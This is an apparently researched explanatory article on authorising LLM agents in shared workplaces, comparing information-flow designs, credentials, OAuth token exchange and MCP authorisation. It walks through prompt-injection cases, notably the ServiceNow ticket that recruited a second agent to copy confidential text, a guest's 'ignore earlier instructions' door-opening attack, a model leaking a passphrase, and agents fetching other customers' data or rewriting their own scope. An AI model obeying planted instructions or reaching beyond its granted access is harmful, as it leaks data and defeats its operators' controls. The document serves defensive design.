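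PACE makes two checks before each tool call. The path check builds a graph of how data reached the call, then looks for a minimum cut that breaks every recorded route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. In practice, this usually means blocking the call. The effect check works out what the call would do and compares that with the capability.

Li and colleagues describe two versions. The one with the stronger guarantees requires the agent's final action to preserve the cut and pass the effect check. All their experiments used the other version, in which the effect check can restore a call that the path check blocked. Untrusted text may therefore influence an action in that version, provided that the user's request authorises the effect. The proof that the recorded routes stay cut doesn't apply to a restored call.

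The tested version preserved most of the agents' usefulness. The next table shows the AgentDojo results. Attack success is for the worst group of attacks on each model.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PACE | Utility, no defence | Utility, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8 | 5.1 | 75.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0 | 8.1 | 73.8 | 72.1 |

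Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. However, 30.8% of one set of injection attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna with PACE. Li and colleagues also let an attacker search for more effective wording to achieve 30 AgentDojo goals outside the user's request. The attacker achieved 21 without a defence and none with PACE, although a sample of 30 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

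When the researchers tested the parts separately, the effect check also stopped every attack in the AgentDojo sample, with utility at 64.6%, compared with 13.6% for the path check. Most of the practical benefit seems to come from comparing effects with the request. In the same experiment, the complete system halved utility on a sample of AgentDyn tasks, from 66.7% to 33.3%, which is a reason for caution about the small utility losses in the main results. The researchers also wrote policies and tool descriptions for each benchmark before the final runs, and a company would have to do the same for its own tools.

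Users often change their minds during a task. They might set a price cap, change an approved travel date or withdraw permission altogether. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) extends request-based authority to cover these changes. It records each grant of authority as a node in a graph, along with everything that depends on that grant. The software can propose a group of related actions, but the proposal grants no authority. Before an action, the software checks only the part of the graph on which that action depends.

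### Letting one value through

A request often leaves out a detail that the agent has to find in text written by someone else. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents CXI, a system that lets such details through one at a time. In the paper's example, a coding agent reads an automated test log that an attacker could have written to. The agent may use the log to identify the file that failed, but the log's contents should not determine which tool the agent runs or mark a change as approved.

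CXI uses typed releases for this. Trusted code takes a value from the log, checks that it is a valid path in the right repository, and releases it for one field of one tool call. The same text has no authority in any other field. The agent may also quote the log in a comment, but if another program later reads that comment and can act on it, the text counts as untrusted again.

Before the tool runs, CXI needs three authorisations for the same recorded action. Every protected field must have a value from a trusted source or a matching release. If the call contains something the tool will interpret, such as a code patch, a validator must have approved its exact effect on the current files. Finally, the call itself needs permission, which the software uses up when it makes the call, so that untrusted text can't make the agent repeat an otherwise valid payment.

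For the small company, trusted code could use the invoice number in a supplier's email to look up the account number in the company's own records, rather than taking it from the email. The intersection rule would still block the payment because the supplier lacks permissions, unless someone endorsed the invoice number.

Santos-Grueiro ran 400 tasks in code repositories and found no unauthorised field, effect or call that got through. The agent completed 231 tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because no validator authorised the effect, and 35 because the agent's authorised work didn't solve the task. Santos-Grueiro also reports no unauthorised execution on AgentDojo, with 199 safe completions in 720 episodes. The AgentDojo counts combine six test conditions, so they don't give a completion rate for CXI. Neither experiment's results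 show how many tasks the same agents would have completed without CXI.

These exceptions require policy work. Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields across 24 kinds of tool action, and a first audit found 18 problems, including releases that weren't tied to a destination and approvals expressed in ordinary language. A validator that accepts too much can let an attack through without breaking any of CXI's rules.

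PACE and CXI also prevent only some kinds of privilege escalation. Suppose Alice asks the agent to pay whichever of two approved invoices is more urgent, and Bob's note leads it to choose the second. PACE could allow this because Alice's request covers both payments, and CXI could allow it if trusted code had released the invoice number from Bob's note. The intersection rule would block the payment because Bob isn't allowed to pay invoices.

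## Equally trusted users who need different access

The intersection rule and the two-label policy disagree about Bob's note only because Alice and Bob have different permissions. If every employee of the company could pay invoices, merge code and post in the team channel, and outsiders could do none of these, the company would gain nothing by keeping names.

### When two labels are enough

Let E be the set of employees, K the set of actions that every one of them may perform, and D the set of people who influenced an action. If D contains only employees, the intersection of their permissions is K, because they all have the same ones. If D contains even one outsider, the intersection is empty. The intersection rule therefore allows an action a exactly when

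D ⊆ E and a ∈ K

A two-label policy treats data as trusted when all its writers belong to E, so it too requires D ⊆ E. The two rules give the same result for every action in K, provided that both deny the action when an author is unknown. The company has to keep tools for actions outside K away from the agent, because a trusted label alone would let the agent do something that no employee may do.

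The result still holds if outsiders share a few permissions with employees, such as opening a support ticket. The company allows the agent to take those actions in untrusted conversations. Two labels are enough whenever there are only two sets of permissions and one contains the other.

*AuthorityLens* (2026), which analyses agent systems by the authority they contain, defines an "authority class" as principals who may perform the same operations on the same resources under the same approval rules. In those terms, all the insiders have to belong to one class, which might be true of a three-person start-up where everybody does everything but usually isn't true of a company with a finance department.

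### One label for two people

In the small company, a two-label policy can't give both Alice and Bob the right access. If trusted notes can't cause payments, Alice can't do her job through the agent. If they can, Bob can cause payments too, a power the company withheld from him.

This matters even if the company trusts Bob. Someone who steals his password can write as him, and Bob might copy a customer's message into a document without reading it closely. His limited permissions normally contain the damage. Under a two-label policy, however, any employee's account works as well as Alice's for getting the agent to pay.

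### Why more levels don't help

Adding a third level, "highly trusted", for finance staff works for payments, but it also makes Alice outrank Bob when the agent merges code.

Suppose each person u has a level ℓ(u), and each action a has a minimum level τ(a). The agent may act if the lowest level among the people who influenced the action is at least τ(a). To let Alice pay but not Bob, the company needs

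ℓ(Alice) ≥ τ(pay) > ℓ(Bob)

To let Bob merge code but not Alice, it needs

ℓ(Bob) ≥ τ(merge) > ℓ(Alice)

The first line puts Alice above Bob, and the second does the reverse. No number of levels can satisfy both. A scale can reproduce people's permissions only if each person may do everything that anyone below them may do. Job titles rarely work like that. For example, a chief executive may outrank everyone and still not be allowed to merge code.

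The company could use a separate label for each action, such as "trusted for payments" and "trusted for merging". Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make the same point when they call trust "action-relative". If E(a) is the set of people who may perform action a, the intersection rule allows a exactly when

D ⊆ E(a)

The intersection rule is therefore a two-label policy with a different list of trusted people for each action. The small company needs three lists: Alice for payments, Bob for merging, and both for posting. Actions with the same list can share a label, so a company with hundreds of tools may need only a few labels.

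### Four designs compared

There are also designs between two labels and the intersection rule. The comparison below covers four:

1. Two labels alone. The company trusts text from every employee and every signed-in customer.
2. Two labels plus the requester's permissions. The requester must also have permission for the action.
3. Only the requester's text trusted. The requester still needs permission, but everyone else's text counts as untrusted.
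4. The intersection rule. Everyone who influenced the action needs permission for it.

In the last three, the software also checks that the requester is allowed to read whatever the agent looks up. Ordinary replies go out without a check, as they do by default in FIDES. For the approval case, suppose Alice and her finance colleague Carol are each allowed to request payments and approve the other's.

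| Case | Right answer | Two labels | Plus requester's permissions | Only requester's text trusted | Intersection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the shared channel, Bob asks for revenue figures that the agent would have to look up | refuse | allowed | refused | refused | refused |
| Bob asks for them after Alice's question has brought them into the conversation | refuse | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
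| Bob's document tells Alice's agent to pay an invoice | refuse | allowed | allowed | refused | refused |
| Bob's document tells Alice's agent to post a notice | allow | allowed | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Alice approves a payment that she requested | refuse | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| One customer asks for another customer's records | refuse | allowed | refused | refused | refused |
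| Bob receives a cached answer that the agent worked out for Alice | refuse | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Checking the requester's permissions doesn't stop the payment in Bob's document, because Alice is the requester and is allowed to make payments. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Trusting only the requester's text stops the payment. It also never allows an action that the intersection rule would refuse, because the requester is then the only influence on the action and has permission for it. But it blocks every action based on a colleague's document, including the harmless notice.

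All four designs fail in the same three rows. In two of them, the agent discloses figures simply by replying where the wrong people can read the reply. Attaching a list of permitted readers to the figures would stop both disclosures. Under the intersection rule, treating replies in the shared channel as posts wouldn't be enough, because Alice and Bob may both post there. In the third row, Alice approves her own payment. Preventing that requires a rule that the requester and the approver be different people, rather than a better label.

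### An instruction in someone else's ticket

The payment in Bob's document has a close counterpart in a real product. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested the AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for internal support tickets. Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records.

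Costello then created an account that could open tickets but couldn't read other people's. He used it to open a ticket, and in the description he instructed any agent reading it to copy the description of a different ticket into this one, or to find another agent that could. When the administrator asked for the ticket to be categorised, the first agent recruited the second, which copied the confidential text. Costello could then read that text in his own ticket from the low-privileged account. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

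The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, so a check on the requester's permissions would have passed, as in the table. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role.

According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow said the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. This was a researcher's test rather than an attack on a real company, and AppOmni sells a product for monitoring such agents. But ServiceNow's reply confirms that the behaviour resulted from the design.

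The intersection rule would have blocked the copy because the low-privileged user had no permission to update tickets. It would also have blocked saving the category the administrator wanted, unless the company allowed ticket authors to influence that field. If users could edit their own tickets, as they can in many systems, the rule would have allowed the copy, since both people could make that edit. Stopping it would then have required a disclosure check, because the low-privileged user wasn't allowed to read the confidential ticket.

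*APEX-Harm* (2026), a benchmark for agents in shared professional workspaces, provides more recent evidence that models follow instructions in what look like internal files. In one task, GLM 5.3 Flash read a note about archive access and wrote the project's passphrase into a shared folder, while also completing the work the user had requested. Fixed injections like this one succeeded against that model 67% of the time.

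### Requests and approvals

Many companies require one person to request a payment and a different person to approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the practice to accounting and notes that it now appears in standard catalogues of security controls, including the one from NIST, the US standards agency.

The intersection rule can't express this requirement, however carefully the company sets its permissions. Adding a person to D can only remove options. An approval has to do the opposite, because Carol's agreement should make possible a payment that Alice couldn't make alone. The payment system therefore needs the approval as a separate input. If u requested payment p and v approved it, the check is

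u ≠ v, u may request p, and v may approve p

The company can solve part of the problem by splitting the permissions. AuthorityLens describes a bank where a case handler may only request payments and a payment reviewer may only approve them. But if the reviewer asks an agent to approve the payment described in the case handler's request, the case handler enters D. The case handler has no permission to approve payments, so the intersection rule refuses a legitimate approval.

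The reviewer could instead approve the payment directly in the banking software. The company could also endorse particular fields of the request, such as its reference number, for use in approvals. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt cite Clark and Wilson's 1987 work on commercial security as a starting point for deciding when this is safe. That work combined separation of duties with certified procedures for changing data.

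Agents can also defeat the requirement while appearing to meet it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* quotes another analysis's point that a human can't approve their own request but agents can, "by routing through each other". If one of Alice's agents requests a payment and another approves it, the log shows two names even though only one person has made a decision. The check should therefore compare the people the agents act for.

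Even that may not be enough if Carol's agent decides on its own whether to approve. The agent has to read Alice's request, so her text influences its decision, and an injection in the request could get the payment approved. A person should give the second approval for payments large enough to need one.

### Two customers on one service

Two customers of the same online service are equally trusted in that both have valid accounts, but neither should see the other's records. Programmers call each customer a tenant. In a common design, the agent's database tool has a parameter for the tenant, and the model fills it in.

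*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested this design in an experiment with 373 trials. In 41 of them, the agent received a plausible reason to look up another customer's data, and in 26 it tried to. The tool served all 26 requests. Such a system can return the wrong customer's data even when its credential checks and database queries work correctly, because the model chooses which customer to look up.

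The paper proposes removing the parameter and having software take the tenant from a verified credential that the agent can't alter. Without the parameter, the model could not express the request. But twelve agents still got around the restriction when they could write to the data that defined their scope, so the paper concludes that the company needs both measures. Enforcement can also slow the database. One way of writing the filter had 57 times the latency of the alternative, although a query that used the database's existing indexes avoided this.

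Documents need the same treatment as database records. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes a retrieval system that attaches ownership details to every passage when it stores a document. The system checks the user's access before searching and filters individual passages afterwards. Customers share the model but not the text it receives. These checks don't cover anything the model learned in training, and the paper describes a separate model for each customer as too expensive at scale.

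### Cached answers

Suppose Alice asks the shared agent how the company did last quarter, and an hour later Bob asks much the same question. The company may use a semantic cache to save time and money. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) explains that such a cache stores each answer with an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new question has a similar enough embedding, the software returns the stored answer.

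If the cache doesn't check who is asking, Bob gets Alice's revenue figures. The cache returns them without calling a tool or the model, so neither a check on tool calls nor a refusal by the model can prevent the leak.

The company could store a reader set with each answer and check that the current requester is in it before reusing the answer. It should also recheck the underlying permissions, because Alice may have lost access to revenue since the morning. A simpler option is a separate cache for each group of people with identical permissions, though the software would then reuse answers less often. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, states that a shared write "must narrow or preserve scope, never silently widen it", a principle that covers caches as well as shared notes.

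Cached answers can also let one user corrupt what another receives. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* presents attacks that exploit cache collisions, in which an answer stored for one question is returned for another. If Bob's question put a false account number in the cache, Alice's agent might later use it for a payment. The software therefore needs to record each cached answer's writers as well as its readers.

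### Cloudflare's shared-agent problem

These cases combine when one agent serves a whole team. In *The Agent Access Model*, an August 2026 paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock calls this "multiplayer access control". Most of the paper concerns tasks with a single authority, fixed before the task starts. Its example of a shared agent works for Alice, who can see revenue data, and Bob, who can't. The agent summarises a thread using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question.

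The agent leaks information if it uses everything it has read, but it is less useful to Alice if it uses only what both she and Bob may see. Reusing an answer from Alice's session for Bob is, in Silverlock's words, "an authorization bug, not a performance optimization". He says existing standards for identity and delegation are useful building blocks, but none tracks each item's source and permissions through retrieval, the model's input, the generated answer, the cache and final delivery. He knows of no widely deployed system that does this, and is not comfortable saying anyone can build one today.

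The model can't be relied on to enforce these differences in access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a model serving several people in one context has no reliable internal record of which information belongs to whom. It cites leakage of roughly 40% on summaries of meetings with several participants, even when the prompt included explicit privacy instructions. The models Yang and colleagues tested had similar trouble. Silverlock discusses three alternatives to relying on the model: isolating each person's work, limiting the agent to what every user is allowed to do, and labelling each item.

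### Isolating each user

The first alternative is to give Alice and Bob what are effectively separate agents. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) present SEAgent, which isolates each user's conversation, tool requests, responses, memory and graph of information flows. They claim that this guarantees non-interference, meaning that nothing one user does can affect the agent's work for another.

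Ji and colleagues' motivating example is a smart home with an owner and a guest. The owner asks the agent to read messages from guests, and the guest tells it to ignore earlier instructions and open the front door. With both requests in one context, the attack often remained feasible against a model trained to resist injection. With separate contexts, the guest's request never reaches the owner's conversation. They consider the problem solved by design and ran no experiments on it.

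But the claim of non-interference is too strong if the users share anything that both the agent and other users can write to. In the same smart home, guests can leave messages through one tool and the owner's agent can read them through another. A guest's text then enters the owner's isolated conversation legitimately, as the support ticket did in AppOmni's test. SEAgent has other policies for dangerous tool results, but they depend on labelling each source "trusted" or "unfiltered", which raises the same problem as Bob's note.

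Isolation is nevertheless common for memory. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) finds that ChatGPT and Claude tie stored memories to one user's account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps everyone's memories in one database and relies on a filter to separate them by user. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on MemLeak, a study with synthetic users in which retrieval from a shared pool returned other users' entries. Dividing the store, filtering by owner or checking who owns the retrieved text could each prevent this.

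With isolation, the agent loses the team's shared context. If Alice tells it that a product launch has moved to May, it can't use that when Bob asks for a schedule, even though Alice would be happy for him to know. She has to put the date in a document that he can read. If a team shares an agent mainly to keep everyone working from the same information, isolation removes much of the benefit.

### Restricting everyone to common permissions

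The second alternative is to give the agent only the permissions that all its users have. For Alice and Bob, that means it can read the planning thread and the incoming mail, and post in the team channel. It can't reveal the revenue figures to Bob because it can't read them.

Common permissions are much easier to implement than the intersection rule, because the software doesn't have to track who influenced what. They are also much stricter: Alice can't pay an invoice even when she works alone, because Bob also uses the agent. The intersection rule would let her pay it, because it considers only the people who influenced an action.

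The restriction gets worse as the team grows. Adding an intern who can read only the planning thread would stop everyone's agent from reading the incoming mail. Someone with fewer permissions who joins the channel later and can read its history may also see things in the agent's old messages that they shouldn't.

Giving users the same permissions doesn't remove the need to separate insiders from outsiders, either, because Mallory's email could still lead the agent to post a false notice. If the agent uses a single service account for everything, the company may not know who asked for what. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the software company Immuta, points out that when a log entry shows that a service account read sensitive data, investigators can't tell from it who authorised the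 access.

This option suits an agent with modest duties, such as answering questions about holiday policy or keeping a team's meeting notes, because few people would miss the permissions it lacks.

### Labelling each item

Silverlock's third alternative is to label every document, tool result and cached answer with its source and permissions. Software would compare these labels with the current requester's rights before an item enters the model's input and again before the answer reaches the requester. The software couldn't rely on the model to preserve the labels.

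The second check is difficult. If the software labels each answer with the combined label of the whole conversation, as FIDES does, then once Alice asks a question about revenue, Bob can't read anything the agent says afterwards.

The software can avoid this by building a fresh input for each answer, including an item only if everyone who will read the answer may read that item. The input for a private reply to Alice can contain the revenue figures, the thread and the mail, while the input for a reply to Bob or a post in the team channel contains only the thread and the mail. The agent would thus limit each message to the permissions its readers share, instead of limiting all its work to the permissions that all users share. It would also recover most of the shared context that isolation gives up.

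This approach requires the company to label every source and keep the labels up to date, and the software to assemble a new input whenever the audience changes. Earlier answers need labels too, or Alice's private answer could appear in Bob's next conversation. Users may find the agent forgetful, because it can't refer in the channel to something it told Alice privately five minutes earlier.

Reader labels also don't stop the agent from making the payment in Bob's document. To do that, the software has to record who wrote each item and check the writers' permissions before the agent acts.

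### The case for coarse labels

All this machinery makes two labels look attractive again. A company can explain them in a sentence, and their simplicity has practical advantages.

With coarse labels, people have fewer policies to write and audit. Ji and colleagues note that very detailed policies may need changing whenever the company adds a tool, while very broad ones raise more false alarms. Their system, SEAgent, gives each tool a few general attributes, such as how sensitive its operation is and whether its output can be trusted. With four policies, no attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another set of injection tests. On a benchmark of ordinary tasks, it raised no false alarms when a task needed one or two tools, and wrongly blocked about 5% of tasks that needed more.

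Those results are impressive for four rules, but they come from tests with one user at a time, so the software never had to tell Alice from Bob. Ji and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms on AgentDojo, where Costa and colleagues had found that a two-label policy considerably reduced the agent's usefulness, but on a different benchmark. Both false alarms involved Wikipedia, which SEAgent had labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it "trusted" in practice, which would fix the false alarms but would also make the system trust text that anyone can edit.

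The intersection rule reuses the company's existing permissions, so it may not need many new policies. However, someone still has to match each tool call to the right permission, and existing permissions are often broader than they should be.

A second argument for coarse labels is that they depend less on knowing exactly who wrote something. If the software mistakes Bob for Carol, a two-label policy produces the same result because both are employees, but the intersection rule might allow a payment that it should refuse. Companies often don't know who wrote a given paragraph of a shared document, but they can much more easily establish that only employees could have written it.

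But a two-label policy is unaffected by the mistake only because it would have let Bob cause the payment anyway. When the software can't tell which employee wrote something, it can count every possible author as an influence, which is inconvenient but safe. Mistaking Mallory for an employee is dangerous under both designs, so both need a reliable record of where text came from.

Employees, unlike strangers, can lose their jobs for planting instructions in a colleague's files, which probably deters most of them. This could be an argument for coarse labels, but the deterrent works only if the company can establish who wrote the instruction, and that requires the detailed record that coarse labels were supposed to make unnecessary. It also doesn't deter someone using a stolen account.

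The strongest argument for using only two labels is that they are often enough for an agent with one user. If Alice's personal agent reads only her own files and mail from outsiders, everything that influences it comes from either Alice or someone with no permissions. Two labels then produce exactly the same decisions as the intersection rule, as long as the agent can't exceed Alice's own permissions. Recording more names would add overhead without changing any decision.

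Whether two labels are enough depends on how many people write what the agent reads, not how many people use it. In AppOmni's test, only the administrator gave the agents a task, but another user had written the ticket. An agent that reads colleagues' documents can safely use two labels if it trusts only its own user's text. If that blocks too much useful work, the agent needs to know the colleagues' names and permissions.

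A company can also mix the two approaches, because the intersection rule amounts to one list of trusted people per action. The list for posting in the team channel or booking a meeting room may include all employees, so a two-label policy is enough for those actions. Payments, code merges and changes to access rights need shorter lists. Starting with those would give the small company most of the protection it needs against Bob's document, without a separate policy for every tool.

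## Passing a user's identity and rights to the agent's tools

If a company decides that only Alice may pay invoices, its payment system has to enforce that rule. The payment system is usually separate software that never receives the conversation between Alice and the agent. It receives a payment request and a credential, the data a program presents to prove which account it is using. The credential determines whose permissions the payment system can check.

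### One payment, three credentials

Suppose Alice asks the agent to pay invoice 1182. The company could have set up the agent's access in any of three ways.

With a shared service account, the agent uses one account of its own for every user. That account needs permission to pay invoices for Alice and to merge code for Bob. If Bob asks for a payment, the payment system can't distinguish his request from Alice's, so the agent's own software would have to refuse it before it reaches the payment system.

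The agent could instead sign in with the credential of whoever is asking. The payment system then checks that user's permissions, but it can't distinguish a payment Alice made herself from one the agent made with her credential. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, treats this as another case of people sharing their passwords. It weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who did something. If the agent pays the wrong account using Alice's credential, the log shows that Alice made the payment.

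The agent can present an acting-for credential, which identifies Alice as the user and the agent as the program acting for her. The payment system can then apply separate limits to each. For example, it could let Alice pay any invoice herself but cap the agent's payments at £1,000.

| Credential | Permissions the payment system can check | Log entry for Alice's request | If Bob asks for the payment |
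|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | the agent's | agent paid invoice 1182 | allowed, unless the agent's software refuses |
| The user's own | the user's | Alice paid invoice 1182 | refused |
| Acting-for | the user's and the agent's | agent paid invoice 1182 for Alice | refused |

Vuppala's article in Biometric Update describes a similar request, in which a hypothetical employee, Emily, wants to view a dashboard. In his preferred design, the agent may only submit one request for viewing access. If Emily presses the agent to grant access directly, the application recognises the caller as the agent and refuses, even though Emily has signed in and confirmed her request. After a person approves the change, a separate service makes it, using a credential that the agent never receives.

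### Mallory's text and Alice's credential

None of these credentials stops a prompt injection. Suppose the agent reads email while working for Alice, and a message from Mallory leads it to request a £900 payment to Mallory's account. The agent sends the request with the same credential it would use for a genuine one. The payment goes through because the credential is valid, Alice may pay invoices, and the agent may pay up to £1,000 for her. Mallory's name isn't in any of the three logs because she never signed in.

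Correct identity limits the damage instead. With the service account, Mallory's email could make the agent merge code as well as pay her, no matter who had made the request. With Alice's credential, the agent couldn't merge code, because Alice can't. With an acting-for credential, the agent could do only what both it and Alice are allowed to do. If that credential covered only paying invoice 1182 to the supplier's account on file, Mallory couldn't get any money. Blocking her influence altogether would require a record of whose text led to the request, which none of these credentials contains.

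### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth 2.0, the standard that many services use for delegated access, lets a user give a program limited rights without handing over a password. The program receives an access token, which it presents with each request. (These tokens have nothing to do with the ones a language model processes.)

RFC 8693, a 2020 extension to OAuth, lets a program trade one token for another. RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards. Applied to Alice's payment, the exchange works like this:

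1. Alice signs in, and the agent's software receives a token for her.
2. The software sends that token to an authorisation server, which issues tokens for the company, and asks for one to use with the payment system.
3. The server applies the company's policy and returns a narrower token.
4. The software presents the new token to the payment system.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
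|---|---|---|
| sub | alice | the user |
| act | company-agent | the program acting for her |
| aud | payment-system | the service that may accept the token |
| scope | invoices:pay | the permission it carries |

If the company's agent passes the job to a second agent, another exchange can put the second agent in the "act" field and nest the first one inside it. Silverlock notes that this keeps the earlier actors for attribution. But the chain lists only the programs that have held the authority and omits the people whose documents those programs read, such as Mallory.

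RFC 8693 also leaves the company to decide what Alice may delegate. The scope in the example covers every invoice. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for one action on one resource, so the token could cover invoice 1182 alone.

### Proving possession of a key

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. According to NIST's post, people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on keeping tokens from attackers.

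RFC 9449, known as DPoP, ties a token to a cryptographic key. The agent's software uses the key to sign a short proof for each request, and the service checks that proof along with the token. If Mallory finds Alice's token in a log file, she can't use it without the key. In Silverlock's design, the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, holds the key. The model can't reveal the key because it never receives it.

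The proof covers the request's method, such as POST, and its target address, but not the request body, the query parameters or the tool's arguments. If the payee and amount are in the body, someone could change them without invalidating the signature. Silverlock therefore has the harness finalize the complete request before checking it, then send exactly that version.

Locking and signing the request protects it from changes after the check, but a prompt injection usually acts earlier, when the model writes the request. If Mallory's email has led the model to enter her account number, the harness will lock, sign and send the request unless another rule restricts the payee.

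### What the Model Context Protocol covers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for agents to connect to tools and data. The company could put its payment system behind an MCP server, and the agent's software would connect to that server as a client. MCP's *Authorization* (2026, version dated 28 July) sets out how such a server should use OAuth.

A client that connects without a token gets an error response with details of where to obtain one and, usually, which scopes it needs. Alice approves the access in her browser, the authorisation server issues a token, and the client includes it in every request. The client has to specify which server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other and must not pass on the client's token. A calendar server therefore can't legitimately use the token it received from Alice's agent on the payment system.

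This protection ends at the MCP server. If the server has to query a separate accounts database, it needs another credential. It could obtain one through a token exchange that keeps Alice's identity, but if it uses a service account, the database can no longer check her permissions. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these relationships may span several systems and organisations, so the people who set up the agent may not know which credential the server uses to reach other systems.

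The specification has other limits. Authorisation is optional, and the rules apply to servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process should take its credentials from its environment. Clients present bearer tokens, so the basic flow doesn't prevent misuse of a stolen token in the way DPoP does. A server can require a scope such as "files:write", but the harness or the server has to supply detailed rules for individual tools and their arguments because, as Silverlock notes, MCP's authorisation layer doesn't.

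Scopes can also build up during a session. If the agent tries something its token doesn't cover, the server's response lists the missing scopes. The client should then request a new token with both the old and new scopes, to keep its existing access. The agent may therefore have its broadest rights late in a session, when it has also read the most outside text.

### AAuth and NIST's agent identity project

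OAuth usually requires a program to be registered with each service before using it. That suits software whose developer chose its services in advance, but an agent may need a new service halfway through a task. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every agent its own identifier, bound to a signing key that any service can verify without prior registration. In the simplest of the protocol's five access modes, a service bases access on the agent's identity alone, while the most elaborate mode involves four parties.

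AAuth is a draft, not a standard. Draft 11, dated 25 September 2026, is an individual submission with no formal standing in the IETF's standards process. It expires on 29 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Silverlock thought an earlier draft could implement part of his own model.

NIST is also working on guidance for this problem. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents (NIST, 2026). NIST asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on controls against prompt injection, and received more than 600 responses.

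Booth and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for. Under the tenets, access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what an agent may do should be separate from what it decides to try. Preventing a confused deputy attack requires several of the tenets together, including least privilege and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement.

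NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet satisfy all ten tenets. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as planned. For now, companies can use the tenets as design advice, but they have no finished NIST example to copy.

### Filtering records before the model reads them

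The choice of credential also matters when the agent reads data. If Bob asks a question and the agent searches the company's documents with a service account, the results may include Alice's revenue figures, and only the model's judgement would prevent the agent from showing them to Bob.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend running the agent's searches with the user's permissions, through the company's existing access system, and filtering the results before they reach the model. If a user can't open a record in the ordinary application, their agent shouldn't be able to retrieve it either.

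The search itself should apply the permissions. If the software instead retrieves the ten best matches and then removes eight that only finance may read, Bob's agent has two documents left, even if the next ten matches included several that he could read. Filtering the results again afterwards is still sensible, because the permissions stored in a search index may be out of date.

This filtering can keep the revenue figures out of a new conversation with Bob, though a shared agent may already have them in its history. It doesn't block Mallory's email in Alice's inbox, because it selects text by who may read it, regardless of who wrote it. Alice is allowed to read her own mail, so a search with her permissions returns Mallory's message too.

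Rittenhouse and Johnson also want a policy engine to check every tool call and refuse any that no rule allows. They consider this default the most critical pattern for securing agents, since it still works when an injection has taken over the model.

### Permissions on single resources

Sharma and Grossman built the AC4A framework to avoid all-or-nothing access. It arranges resources in a tree, so permission for a month of Alice's calendar covers every day in that month.

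For each call, a function written by the application's developer lists the permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted. For one action, such as reading, let N be the resources the call needs and H₁ to Hₖ the resources covered by the user's grants. What remains is

R = N \ (H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ Hₖ)

AC4A allows the call only if R is empty for every action the call needs. Suppose the agent may read June 2026 but requests everything from 15 June to 15 July. R then contains the first half of July, so AC4A refuses the call and shows what is missing, and the user can decide whether to grant it.

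The application doesn't have to calculate R exactly. If it overstates what is missing, AC4A refuses some harmless calls but remains safe. Sharma and Grossman say the check is sound as long as the calculation never returns resources outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned an empty set would meet it and allow every call. The calculation must also never leave out a needed resource that the user hasn't granted.

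The same permissions work for agents that use a browser. AC4A covers forbidden parts of a page with dark boxes before the agent sees it. A configuration file identifies those parts. Anything it doesn't identify stays visible, so protected information could appear if a website changed its layout and the file's rules stopped matching. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working configuration for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but they regard the need to keep such files correct as AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

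They evaluated AC4A with two demonstrations. In a tic-tac-toe game, it prevented the agent from reading or deleting past games until the user allowed each. The other demonstration was a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet:

- With permission to read June, the agent couldn't read July or create an event on 29 June.
- With permission to read flights, it could search for one but couldn't book flight DL 1847 until the user granted that specific booking.
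- After the booking, it still couldn't read the credit card details without a further grant.

The researchers deliberately triggered the forbidden requests, and AC4A handled them correctly through both the applications' APIs and the browser. The researchers report no attack success rate and no count of tasks completed or wrongly refused. The demonstrations show that the mechanism can work on real websites, but not how much trouble it would cause in daily use or whether users would choose sensible permissions.

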